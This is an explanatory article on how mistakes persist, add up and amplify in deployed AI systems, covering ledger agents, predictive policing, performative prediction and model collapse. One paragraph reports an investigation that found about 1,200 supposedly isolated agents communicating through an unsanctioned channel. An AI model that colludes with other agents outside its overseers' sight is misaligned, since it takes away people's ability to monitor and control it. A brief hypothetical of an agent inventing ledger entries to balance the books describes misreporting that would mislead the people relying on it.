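# Feedback loops and the accumulation of mistakes in deployed AI systems

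## Open loops, closed loops and three ways mistakes build up

A deployed AI system has a feedback loop when its outputs, or the changes they cause elsewhere, become part of what it later works from. Loops matter for reliability because a wrong output can become part of the system's next case. Without a loop, a wrong output may still cause harm wherever people use it, but it doesn't affect how the system handles the next case.

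A hypothetical company uses a classifier to label its incoming invoices as travel, furniture, office supplies and so on. The invoices come from unrelated suppliers, and the classifier processes them one at a time without keeping a record of earlier ones. If it labels a train ticket as furniture, only that label is wrong. The company also uses an agent, a language model that works through a task in steps using software tools, to keep a single ledger for a month. The agent books payments, looks up balances, matches payments to bills and writes the month-end report, and much of the information it consults is its own earlier work. If it books a train ticket as furniture, the furniture account is wrong from that day on, and so is any report that draws on it. The agent may also find the entry a week later and treat it as a precedent for the next ticket.

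The invoice classifier is an *open-loop deployment*, a use of an AI system in which no output affects any later input. The ledger agent is a *closed-loop deployment*, a use in which outputs shape some later inputs. Both terms describe a use rather than a model, since one language model could do either job. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction for systems that inform decisions about loans, college admissions or police patrols. It adds that memory alone does not close a loop. Suppose a clerk checks a random sample of invoices every month and engineers retrain the classifier on the clerk's labels. The classifier changes over time, but its decisions don't influence the change, so the loop stays open. If the clerk instead checks only the invoices that the classifier flagged as doubtful, its decisions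 determine which invoices it is retrained on, and the loop closes.

A *feedback channel* is a route by which an output returns as input. The ledger agent has several. Its context, the text the model reads before each step, contains its own earlier steps. The agent may also keep notes in a memory that outlasts the context. It both writes and reads the ledger. Other agents may act on its figures and send back messages based on them. The outside world responds too. For example, a supplier the agent has paid twice may issue a credit note, which then arrives as a new item to book. Training data is the slowest channel. *Predictive Minds* (2023) lists three ways a model's outputs can reach a later model: text published on the internet, fine-tuning on users' conversations, and continuous online learning. It also notes that developers trained new generations of models only about once a year, so any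 such loop was slow.

### What control engineers mean by closing the loop

Control engineers use the same two words with almost the opposite associations. For them, closing the loop means measuring the result and using it to correct the action. A Pearson textbook on feedback control begins with a household furnace controlled by a thermostat. A furnace on a timer is open-loop, because it burns for the same hour however warm the house is. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in physical systems, describes an open-loop controller as one that selects its input without measuring the controlled outcome during execution. Such a controller cannot correct its own errors, so an engineer would ordinarily add feedback to fix a drifting system.

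In dead reckoning, a navigator without landmarks or satellites calculates each new position from the last estimated position, speed, heading and elapsed time. An error in one estimate therefore passes into all the later ones. A control engineer would call this procedure open-loop because it uses no measurement of the ship's true position, but it is closed-loop by the definition given above for AI deployments, because each output is the starting point for the next.

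Both descriptions are right, because a loop can carry either the system's own earlier output or a measurement of how things actually stand. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) separates the two formally. In each round, the system produces an output, a feedback signal is computed from that output and outside information, and the system updates on the signal. If the outside information is missing or uninformative, only the system's output circulates. This happens when a ledger agent checks new entries only against its own old ones. Checking them against the bank statement as well would bring in outside information.

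Most agents combine open and closed loops, and *Physical AI* likewise calls the engineers' distinction a spectrum. Measuring an error doesn't guarantee that the agent will correct it. Suppose the bank statement shows a balance 50 euros above the ledger's, and the agent posts the adjustment with the wrong sign. The gap is now 100 euros, and repeating the procedure will widen it again. Engineers call this positive feedback, and course material from Toronto Metropolitan University gives the example of a live microphone in front of a speaker. A closed loop can therefore correct mistakes, preserve them or spread them. Pagan and colleagues reached the same conclusion about bias in automated decisions, which feedback can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce.

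### Adding up, persisting, amplifying

The statement that mistakes accumulate has at least three meanings, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

Mistakes *add up* whenever a system that sometimes makes them keeps running. A classifier that mislabels one invoice in a hundred will mislabel about ten in a thousand. Only the number of mistakes grows, and this can happen without a feedback loop.

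A mistake *persists* when it remains in something the system keeps using. The agent in *Learning to Remember* (2026) kept a running record of expenses and had to add purchases of 145.50 and 25.99, but its memory held a total of 166.49 instead of 171.49. It then answered later questions about spending incorrectly even when it found the right entry. Of the 57 wrong answers in that test, 37 came from faulty records and 20 from faulty reasoning at the time of the question. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) found transactions that agents had left out, entered twice or invented, including a "sandwich" that nobody in the source conversation had mentioned. An agent with a faulty record can report a false total even if it makes no further mistakes.

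Mistakes *amplify* when one raises the chance of another. The ledger agent amplifies a mistake if it notices that the books do not balance and invents an entry to make them balance. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that has learned from human drivers that braking usually follows braking. Once it brakes by mistake, its own last action becomes a reason to brake again. Language models can similarly become more likely to make errors when their context contains their own earlier errors, which is called self-conditioning. *ReCAPA* (2026) measures amplification with an error propagation rate, defined as the increase in the chance of an error a given number of steps after a first error, compared with runs that had no such first error.

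That comparison still mixes persistence with amplification, because an old wrong total makes later answers wrong without any new mistake. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by testing small open-weight models on chains of tool calls in which each call depended on the previous result. In chains of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B got 57% of calls right when the researchers supplied a correct history and 18% when it worked from its own. Across all the models, none of the 869 calls made after a mistake matched the answer key. But the key assumed values that a model could no longer work out after a mistake, so the researchers rescored each call by whether it continued correctly from the value the model held. On that measure, a previous mistake lowered accuracy by about 15% for Llama and 32% for a second small model, in relative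 terms. Most of the apparent collapse was therefore an old mistake persisting, and a smaller part was amplification. The uncertainty intervals are wide (2% to 27% for Llama), and the calls required little more than applying a parity rule and copying a number.

A real counterpart of the ledger agent shows the same ambiguity. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports on AccountingBench, in which Penrose Labs had language models from mid-2025 close a software company's books each month for a year. The strongest models were typically within 1% of a human accountant's balances after the first month, but overall balances later diverged by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The researchers spoke of compounding errors, but a balance is a running sum, so the divergence alone does not show whether fresh mistakes added up, old ones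 were left in place, or the error rate grew.

### A two-state model

A simple model shows how much persistence matters. A run is *off-track* while an earlier mistake remains uncorrected, and on track otherwise. At each step, an on-track run goes off-track with probability *e*, and an off-track run gets back on track with probability *r*, its *recovery rate*. (Recoverability, a related but distinct notion in imitation learning, concerns the cost of one wrong action when an expert takes over afterwards.) Each step spent off-track counts as one mistake.

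Let p(t) be the chance that the run is off-track at step t, with p(0) = 0. A run can be off-track because it has just left the track or because it was off already and failed to return:

p(t) = e × [1 − p(t−1)] + (1 − r) × p(t−1)

The solution is

p(t) = e/(e + r) × [1 − (1 − e − r)^t]

The expected number of mistakes is the sum of p(1), p(2) and so on up to the last step. The results for e = 0.01 are as follows.

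| | Mistakes in 100 steps | Mistakes in 1,000 steps | Chance of being on track at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 1 | 10 | 99% |
| r = 0.5 | 1.9 | 20 | 98% |
| r = 0.1 | 8.4 | 90 | 91% |
| r = 0 | 37 | 901 | 37% |

The invoice classifier, whose inputs are independent, is a special case of the same formula. It has a 99% chance of labelling the next invoice correctly whether or not it has just made a mistake, so its recovery rate is 0.99. In a closed loop, the recovery rate can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

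As long as r is above zero, the expected number of mistakes ends up proportional to the length of the run, with a steeper slope when r is lower. An off-track spell lasts 1/r steps on average, so each departure leads to an average of two mistakes at r = 0.5 and ten at r = 0.1. A run ten times as long has about ten times as many departures.

Without recovery, the expected number of mistakes in a short run grows roughly with the square of the run's length. A run twice as long has twice as many chances to go off-track, and each departure affects twice as many later steps on average. The expected number is close to eN²/2, where N is the number of steps, and it rises from 0.53 in 10 steps to 1.97 in 20. This quadratic growth cannot last, because a run can make at most one mistake per step. After a few hundred steps almost every run is off-track and the count grows by about one per step, reaching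 901 mistakes in 1,000 steps. Spencer and colleagues describe a similar contrast in imitation learning between worst-case error that grows with the square of a task's length and error that grows in proportion to it.

The chance of finishing 100 steps without a single mistake does not depend on recovery. It is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 37%, in every row of the table. People usually have this calculation in mind when they warn that small error rates compound. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that at 99% per step, the chance of a run without mistakes falls below one half at step 69. The paper treats the formula only as a baseline, since an agent may err, recover and still succeed. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, similarly calls independent compounding a useful null model and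 not an established law.

The model also helps in interpreting measurements whose meaning seems obvious. *How Fast Do Agents Rot* (2026) reports that agents' accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and concludes that the risk of error rises during a run. The risk may rise, but a constant *e* and a low, constant *r* would also produce a decline, because more runs are off-track by the end.

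A result in *Beyond pass@1* (2026) is harder to explain. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where compounding would predict 33.0%. The paper's explanation is that agents persist in their errors. In the two-state model, persistence cannot cause such a shortfall, because it doesn't make the first mistake happen sooner, and any recovery raises success above the compounding prediction. Something else must have changed with length, perhaps the difficulty of each step. The average across the paper's ten models was instead higher than compounding would predict. It fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, while compounding from the average would give about 34%.

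Data from real agents give rough values for *e* and *r*. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses step-by-step labels, checked by human annotators, for agent runs in software engineering and computer use. After a correct step, the next one was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. Taken at face value, these figures give recovery rates of about 0.60 and 0.42. The model then predicts 4.8 and 11 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 3 and 5.3 if steps were independent.

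These recovery rates are probably too high. Each step was labeled on its own, so a sensible step that follows from a false premise can count as correct. In 84.1% of the failed runs, the last step looked correct. Only 30.5% of runs with at least one mistake ended with the task solved.

The two-state model's rates never change, so it can't represent an agent that becomes harder to correct the longer it has been wrong. It also treats *e* as fixed, although feedback can lower it, as when the ledger agent copies the treatment of a supplier from an earlier, correct entry. The model also leaves out mistakes that can't be undone, such as sending money to a fraudster. Wang and colleagues add a third state for these, irreversible failure. In their illustration, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03 per step, and an uncorrected error becomes irreversible with probability 0.05. Raising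 the recovery rate from 0 to 0.25 increases the chance of avoiding irreversible failure for 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6.

### The loop or the recovery rate

The two examples suggest that loop structure determines whether mistakes accumulate in a deployment. If so, an assessor who knows that a deployment is closed-loop knows the most important thing about its errors over time, and closed-loop deployments should resemble one another more than they resemble open-loop ones.

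The rival claim is that the recovery rate determines how mistakes accumulate. If so, closed-loop deployments differ enormously among themselves, and those that catch mistakes quickly behave much like open-loop ones. The model's results tend to support this claim as far as the number of mistakes is concerned. Closing the loop raises the expected mistakes in 100 steps from 1 to 1.9 if the agent corrects half of its off-track states at each step, and to 37 if it corrects none. But the model also partly supports the first claim, because mistakes cannot persist or amplify in a deployment where no output returns as input.

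Much then depends on what determines the recovery rate. Rahman and colleagues found that it varied with the task and the feedback from the environment, but not with the software framework around the model. This favours the rival claim, but it also suggests a version of the first claim that might hold. If a ledger agent recovers because it receives a bank statement, and fails to recover because it receives only its own entries, then the structure of the loop does matter, including details that the terms "open" and "closed" leave out.

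## Deployments whose inputs are independent or only appear so

The usual argument is that mistakes do not accumulate in an open-loop deployment because no output reaches a later input. A wrong label from the invoice classifier this month won't cause more wrong labels next month. The classifier's errors on different invoices are also uncorrelated, and the mix of invoices stays the same from month to month, so the company can predict later mistakes using only the error rate in a random sample of checked invoices. If 10 labels in a sample of 1,000 are wrong, it can expect about 100 wrong labels among the next 10,000 invoices.

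The argument is sound if its premises hold, but real deployments often violate them. Some violations cause many mistakes at once without any feedback. Others are slow feedback loops that close outside the software, so an engineering diagram doesn't show them.

### Hidden routes back

A classifier without memory or retraining can look open-loop and still influence its later inputs. For example, an invoice classifier's labels might feed a spending report, and a manager who sees that furniture is over budget might ban furniture purchases. The ban changes which invoices arrive next month, and if many of the "furniture" invoices were really for train tickets, it rests on a mistake. Suppliers may react too. If the company pays for office supplies sooner than for anything else, suppliers have a reason to write "office supplies" on every invoice.

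Separation between copies of a system can also fail. In August 2026, an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been communicating through an unsanctioned channel (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). To show that outputs never reach later inputs, an assessor therefore has to examine both the software and the people and networks around it.

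### Errors with a common cause

Even when no output returns, mistakes on different cases can share a cause. Suppose every pair of cases has the same correlation ρ between their errors. With N cases and an error rate p, the expected number of mistakes is still Np, but its variance is

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

The last factor is 1 when cases are independent, but with many cases it becomes large even for a tiny ρ. For 10,000 cases and an error rate of 1%, the expected number of errors is 100 whatever the value of ρ, and the spread is as follows.

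| Correlation between cases | Standard deviation of the number of mistakes | Independent cases that would be equally informative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 14 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 |

Without correlation, the company can expect between 80 and 120 mistakes in most months. With a correlation of 0.01, a month with no mistakes or one with 250 would not be unusual.

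A correlation of 0.01, which sounds negligible, can arise in quite different situations. The classifier might make no mistakes in half the months and mislabel 2% of invoices in the other half, perhaps because a large supplier with a confusing format bills every second month. Or it might mislabel 0.9% of invoices in 99 months out of 100 and 10.9% in the other, when a software update garbles the scanned text. Both patterns have an average error rate of 1%, a correlation of about 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 100 mistakes a month. But the second produces about 90 mistakes in most months and about 1,090 in the month of the update.

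Correlation between errors undermines the claim that a sample gives the error rate. If cases are independent, a sample of 1,000 estimates a 1% error rate with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard error for a sample from a single month is about 1 point, and checking all 10,000 invoices from that month would barely reduce it, because they all share that month's conditions. Spreading the sample over a year helps in the supplier case but much less in the software update case, because a year has an 89% chance of containing no bad month.

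Shared error is easy to confuse with feedback because both make mistakes cluster. In either of the two patterns above, an invoice has about a 2% chance of a wrong label if the classifier mislabelled another invoice from the same month, and about a 1% chance if it labelled that one correctly. The error propagation rate from *ReCAPA* could therefore show apparent amplification in a system that has no loop. Correcting one label by hand and rerunning the rest of the month distinguishes the two, because some later outputs change if there is feedback, while the other labels stay the same if the errors only share a cause.

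Correcting mistakes promptly can stop feedback, but it doesn't keep a shared cause from producing more mistakes. To prevent those, the company has to find the cause or use a second system that fails on different cases.

A second system that makes different mistakes may be hard to find. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%, and 42% for 349 models on another, where it would give 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and architectures. One model from Google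 and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

These figures concern different models on the same case, and the invoice example one model on different cases. They matter when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers. In their hiring simulation, 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' rankings had been independent. No firm in the simulation saw another's decision, though to a rejected applicant the result looks like an early mistake carried from firm to firm.

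### Changes in the stream of cases

An error rate also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the classifier mislabels 0.5% of invoices from familiar suppliers and 10% of those from new ones. If 5% of invoices come from new suppliers, the overall error rate is about 1%. If the company expands abroad and that share rises to 20%, the error rate becomes 2.4%, although the classifier hasn't changed and none of its outputs have become inputs.

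Pagan and colleagues distinguish such outside changes, for example a pandemic or a financial crisis, from changes that the deployed model causes. The two are hard to tell apart from the data alone, because in both cases the newest inputs no longer resemble the old ones. Engineers usually respond to either by retraining on recent data. That is sensible after an expansion abroad, but when the model itself caused the change, the recent data already contain its influence, and retraining on them completes the feedback loop.

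Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and sorted the feedback loops by what the decision changes. They then simulated each loop in a recommender system that decides which of 1,000 users, in two groups, should see an item.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | People with foreign accents give up on a speech recogniser that misunderstands them | One group shrank from 504 users to 89 |
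| Individual | What people are actually like | News recommendations shift readers' opinions | Interests polarised |
| Feature | What the system can observe about them | A repaid loan raises a credit score | An initial measurement bias disappeared |
| Outcome | The result that the system predicts | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Predictions settled about 0.2 away from true interest, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
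| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer learns only about the people it hired | Errors vanished quickly for one group and slowly for the other |

The first four loops pass through the outside world, and the last passes through training data. One deployment can have several loops at once. For example, a lender's decision may affect a customer's finances and credit score, and may also determine whether the lender learns if that customer would have repaid. Some loops have an adversarial version, in which people respond strategically, such as by opening extra credit lines to look more creditworthy.

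Each simulation's result depends on strong assumptions. The sampling loop shrank one group because every user who didn't get the recommendation left and newcomers tended to join the larger group. The feature loop removed a bias because each new click accurately measured what users liked.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing is the standard example of a feedback loop that runs through training data. Software forecasts where crime will occur, the police patrol there, and the crimes they discover become data for the next forecast. *FairSense* (2025), which presents a method for simulating long-term fairness, notes that a brief rise in crime or one inaccurate prediction can start the loop. Each forecast depends on earlier ones, though it may look like a separate case, because the police find little crime in places they don't patrol.

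Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled this feedback loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), using an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn at random determines which area a single officer visits, and the ball is put back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour is added. The share of each colour therefore represents both the area's recorded crime and its chance of being patrolled.

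If both areas have the same crime rate, the shares do not settle at one half. They settle at a random value whose distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start, so the system never learns that the areas are alike. If the rates differ, the result is more extreme. Let x be area A's share of the balls, and let a and b be the chances of discovering a crime on a visit to A or B. A's expected share of the new balls is then

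x × a / [x × a + (1 − x) × b]

With a = 10% and b = 11%, dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give A 47.6% of them. But even if the urn starts with that share, only 45.2% of new balls will be A's, because B has both more crime and more patrols to find it. The new balls lower A's share of the urn, so A gets a smaller share of later balls too. Ensign and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the process ends with every patrol in area B.

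The proof concerns the long run, which can be very long. On average, the number of A balls grows as the number of B balls raised to the power 10/11. If the urn starts with ten of each, A will still get about a third of the patrols after 30,000 recorded crimes. The loop works faster when the areas differ more and old records expire. One simulation used estimates of drug use in Oakland and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 days, the urn moved towards sending all patrols to the neighbourhood with more crime, which should have received 56.7% of them in proportion to its share of crime across the two neighbourhoods.

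Real systems also use crimes that residents report, which do not depend on where officers go. Ensign and colleagues stress that such reports weaken the loop without removing it, though their formula suggests that the weakening can be large. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, Area A, with a crime rate of 10% against 11% in the other area, gets 46.4% of the patrols instead of none. Its correct share is 47.6%. The busier of the two Oakland neighbourhoods gets 59.9%, compared with a correct share of 56.7%. A modest amount of outside information therefore replaces runaway feedback with a small, stable error. These results assume that reports reflect true crime rates, but the paper notes considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

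The paper's remedy is to discard some of the discovered crimes. If officers go to one area 90% of the time, the system ignores 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. The ratio of recorded crimes between the two areas then matches the ratio of their crime rates. The loop still exists, since patrols determine what officers find, but it no longer distorts the estimate. With this filter, the shares in the simulated urns approached the correct values. Filtered forecasts from PredPol, a commercial policing system, also fluctuated around the correct ratio instead of varying widely from run to run.

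A more realistic study, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), found a less regular pattern. It simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore with real crime records, comparing PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older method that uses simpler statistics to send officers where crime has recently been high. PredPol was more accurate on average and usually fairer. But its distribution of patrols across neighbourhoods became more unequal in every scenario, while that of hot-spot policing became more unequal in 75% of scenarios with a short crime history and 37.5% with a long one. The feedback loop is therefore older than predictive software, and a system that starts out fairer can still become less fair more quickly.

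The amplification in Baltimore varied over time, because changes in actual crime sometimes drew patrols elsewhere for a while. Its direction varied too. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when Semsar and colleagues gave PredPol only records of aggravated assault, but towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios when they gave it all crime records.

All this evidence comes from models and simulations. The paper also describes a randomised trial in Los Angeles, which found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when an algorithm chose the hot spots and days when analysts did. But the trial compared individual days and did not track where patrols concentrated after the algorithm had been in use for a long time.

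### Predictions that change what they predict

In the urn model, patrols change what the police record but not how much crime occurs. Predictions can also change the outcome itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. Its main example is a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts often have the opposite effect. If an app predicts a jam and drivers avoid the road, the jam may never form.

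In the theory, a model has parameters θ, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying it. Retraining means choosing new parameters that minimise the expected loss, a measure of prediction error, on data from the current model's D(θ). A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model.

The coin-flip example also applies to loans. Suppose a bank has two types of customer, who default 60% and 40% of the time if it treats everyone alike. Each point by which the bank's prediction differs from 50% moves the actual default rate 0.3 points in the same direction. The first model predicts 60% for the riskier type. The bank acts on this, and 63% default. The retrained model predicts 63%, after which 63.9% default, then 64.2%, and the rate settles at 64.3%. The predictions are then perfectly calibrated, so a sample of past loans would show nothing wrong, although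 the model itself has caused 4.3 points of the default rate.

Settling is not guaranteed. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε is the most the data distribution can shift per unit change in the parameters. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, which keeps each retrained model close to the best fit. The smoothness constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks toward zero if that factor is below 1.

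If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In the simplest counterexample, the outcome is always 0 when the prediction is one half or higher, and always 1 otherwise. A model that predicts 1 leads to outcomes of 0, so the retrained model predicts 0, which leads to outcomes of 1, and the predictions alternate forever. An app that sends all drivers to whichever road was empty yesterday would behave similarly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, states the same conditions and adds that even when they hold, the model approaches the stable point without reaching it, so practitioners stop once the updates are small enough. Deep neural networks, including language models, generally do not have a strongly convex loss, so the guarantee does not cover them.

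A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one either. In the loan example, the bank would minimise its average squared error by predicting 75% for the riskier customers and 25% for the safer ones. The actual rates would then be 67.5% and 32.5%. These predictions are further from the actual rates than the stable model's, but the outcomes are easier to predict, so the error falls from 0.230 to 0.225. A bank that cared only about accuracy would have a reason to push its riskier customers further towards default. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) raises a related worry about firms that use predictive models to steer people towards outcomes the firms profit from more.

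Performativity also weakens the link between a sample and the wider population. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose predictions affect its existing users, its potential users or both. In the worst case, existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks better on the developer's sample than it is for everyone else. The researchers prove limits on how large this gap can be. They also find that the more a model changes the world, the less its developer can learn from the world. Retraining on the distorted sample can still tighten the limits on the gap.

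### Models trained on the output of models

Generative models can create a feedback loop when later models train on the text and images they leave on the internet. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the resulting decline model collapse. At first, a model loses information about rare cases, the tails of the original distribution. Later, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

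Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a fact appears in one text out of 10,000, and a perfect model generates 10,000 texts for its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 37%. If none does and the successor trains only on those texts, the fact is lost permanently, because later generations have no source to recover it from. In the two-state model, the recovery rate is zero. Models that cannot represent the true distribution and training procedures that don't find the best fit add to the effect.

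To test this on a language model, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Performance fell only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

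Others objected to the assumption that new data replace old data, since text from before the spread of language models still exists and developers can keep using it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, the error on held-out stories rose with every generation. When the output was added to the original stories and all earlier output, the error stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data did not by itself explain the difference, since performance also declined, though more slowly, when the researchers used equally large datasets that were entirely synthetic.

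A simplified mathematical case shows why the original data matter. Each generation fits a linear model to data that include its predecessors' output, and each fit adds random error. If new data replace the old, every generation's error carries over in full, so the total after n generations is n times the first generation's error. If the data grow but stay entirely synthetic, the error from generation i is weighted by only 1/i, and the total grows like the logarithm of n. If new data are added to the old, including the original data, the error from generation i is weighted by at most 1/i², so the total never exceeds 1.65 times the first generation's error.

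| Generations | Replacing the data | Growing but entirely synthetic data | Adding to the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | at most 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | at most 1.63 |

The values are approximate multiples of the first model's error. Accumulating data worked less well in one of the experiments. Variational autoencoders, a type of image model, still got worse, though much more slowly than under replacement, and they stopped producing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds, citing earlier work, that a model at the end of such a process performs worse than one trained only on real data.

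Other results seem to contradict the reassuring ones, but much of the conflict comes from differing definitions of model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight in the 28 papers they examined. For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a model avoids collapse if its error stays below some limit. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The model's error can still stay below a limit in that case, so both results can be true of the same model.

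Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the OPT-125m results. The error measure rose at first, then levelled off at roughly 12% to 50% above the first model's, which does not fit the common picture of models degrading until they are useless. They conclude that the catastrophic scenarios depend on developers throwing away their old data, and that the loss of rare cases is the more realistic danger. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent assessments. But the experiments by Shumailov and colleagues with 10% of the original data point to the same conclusion.

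On the internet, many models learn from one another's output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network with an arrow from each source of data to every model that trains on it. Some sources are stable, such as a collection of human writing or a model that is no longer updated. They prove that a model escapes collapse if every source it learns from is either stable or gets data from a stable source, directly or through other models. A model that trains only on its own output collapses, and so does any model that trains on that output, even if it also trains on a stable source.

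The proofs cover linear regression and a broader family of statistical estimators, and the experiments use small image datasets, so the exact condition may not carry over to large language models. Within those limits, a model's error can stay under control indefinitely even if it trains on synthetic data, as long as all its sources trace back to something stable.

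## Covariate shift: when a system's own actions change what it sees

Police patrols and retrained models change their later inputs over days or months. A self-driving car changes its inputs many times a second, because each turn of the wheel changes the next camera image. If the car drifts towards the edge of the road, its camera records images unlike most of its training data, and the car becomes more likely to steer badly. A difference between a system's training inputs and its inputs in use is called *covariate shift*, and in this case the system's own actions cause it.

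Researchers have studied this problem most closely in imitation learning, where a system learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. The field's theorems about closed loops allow the harm from mistakes to grow with the square of a task's length, in proportion to it, exponentially, or not at all, although the best-known theorem seems to confirm that a loop makes mistakes compound.

### Copying a driver

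The simplest kind of imitation learning is *behavior cloning*. Developers record the situations an expert faced, called states, and the action the expert chose in each. They then train a model to predict the action from the state, as if every pair were a separate labelled example. The trained model is a policy, a rule that assigns actions to states. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the method to Dean Pomerleau's work on a self-driving vehicle in the late 1980s. Pomerleau drove the vehicle, recorded coarse camera images and steering angles, and trained a small neural network to predict the angle from the image. Language models that learn to predict the next word of human text imitate in the same sense.

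The chapter describes researchers trying this in a racing game. A simple linear model predicted the human player's steering well, and it did about as well on recordings held back from training as on the training data, so by the usual standards of machine learning nothing was wrong. But when the model drove, it failed three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra training data fixed this.

Spencer and colleagues' example of a car that keeps braking because it has just braked shows how a low error on recordings can hide such a fault. Suppose a driver switches between accelerating and braking once every 100 steps. A policy that repeats the previous action agrees with the driver on 99% of the recorded steps, because the recording always supplies the driver's previous action. On the road, the policy receives its own previous action, so it never switches, and a car that starts out accelerating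 will never brake. A real learner also uses the traffic lights and pedestrians, but the previous action predicts the next one so well that the learner may give the rest too little weight. Developers of self-driving cars have reported this latching effect with steering, braking and speed.

Researchers disagree about the cause. In 2019, de Haan and colleagues attributed such failures to causal misidentification, in which the learner mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's decision for the reason behind it. One symptom is that giving the learner more information, such as its past actions, can make it drive worse. Spencer and colleagues reply that in the experiments they examined, the learner could observe everything that influenced the expert, so cloning would have found the right rule with unlimited data from every kind of situation and a model able to represent the expert.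 They blame limited data, limited models and covariate shift, and accept the causal diagnosis only where the expert responds to something hidden from the learner. The dispute matters in practice because developers who face covariate shift can measure how far the learner's states differ from the expert's and adjust the training accordingly.

### How one mistake can cost T²e

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the extra loss from cloning an expert can grow with the square of the task's length. Its bound uses e, the chance that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits in T steps. Held-out recordings of the expert can be used to estimate e. The bound assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and that the loss at each step is between 0 and 1.

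Until its first mistake, the learner does exactly what the expert would do, so it reaches the same states with the same probabilities. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most e(t), its error rate at that step on the states the expert reaches.

After that mistake the learner may be in a state that no demonstration contains, and the error rate on the expert's states no longer limits anything. In the worst case, step t and all later steps cost 1 each, which makes T − t + 1 in total. Multiplying each chance by its cost and adding up gives

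extra cost ≤ e(1) × T + e(2) × (T − 1) + … + e(T) × 1

No multiplier is larger than T, and the error rates sum to Te, so the extra cost is at most T × Te, or T²e.

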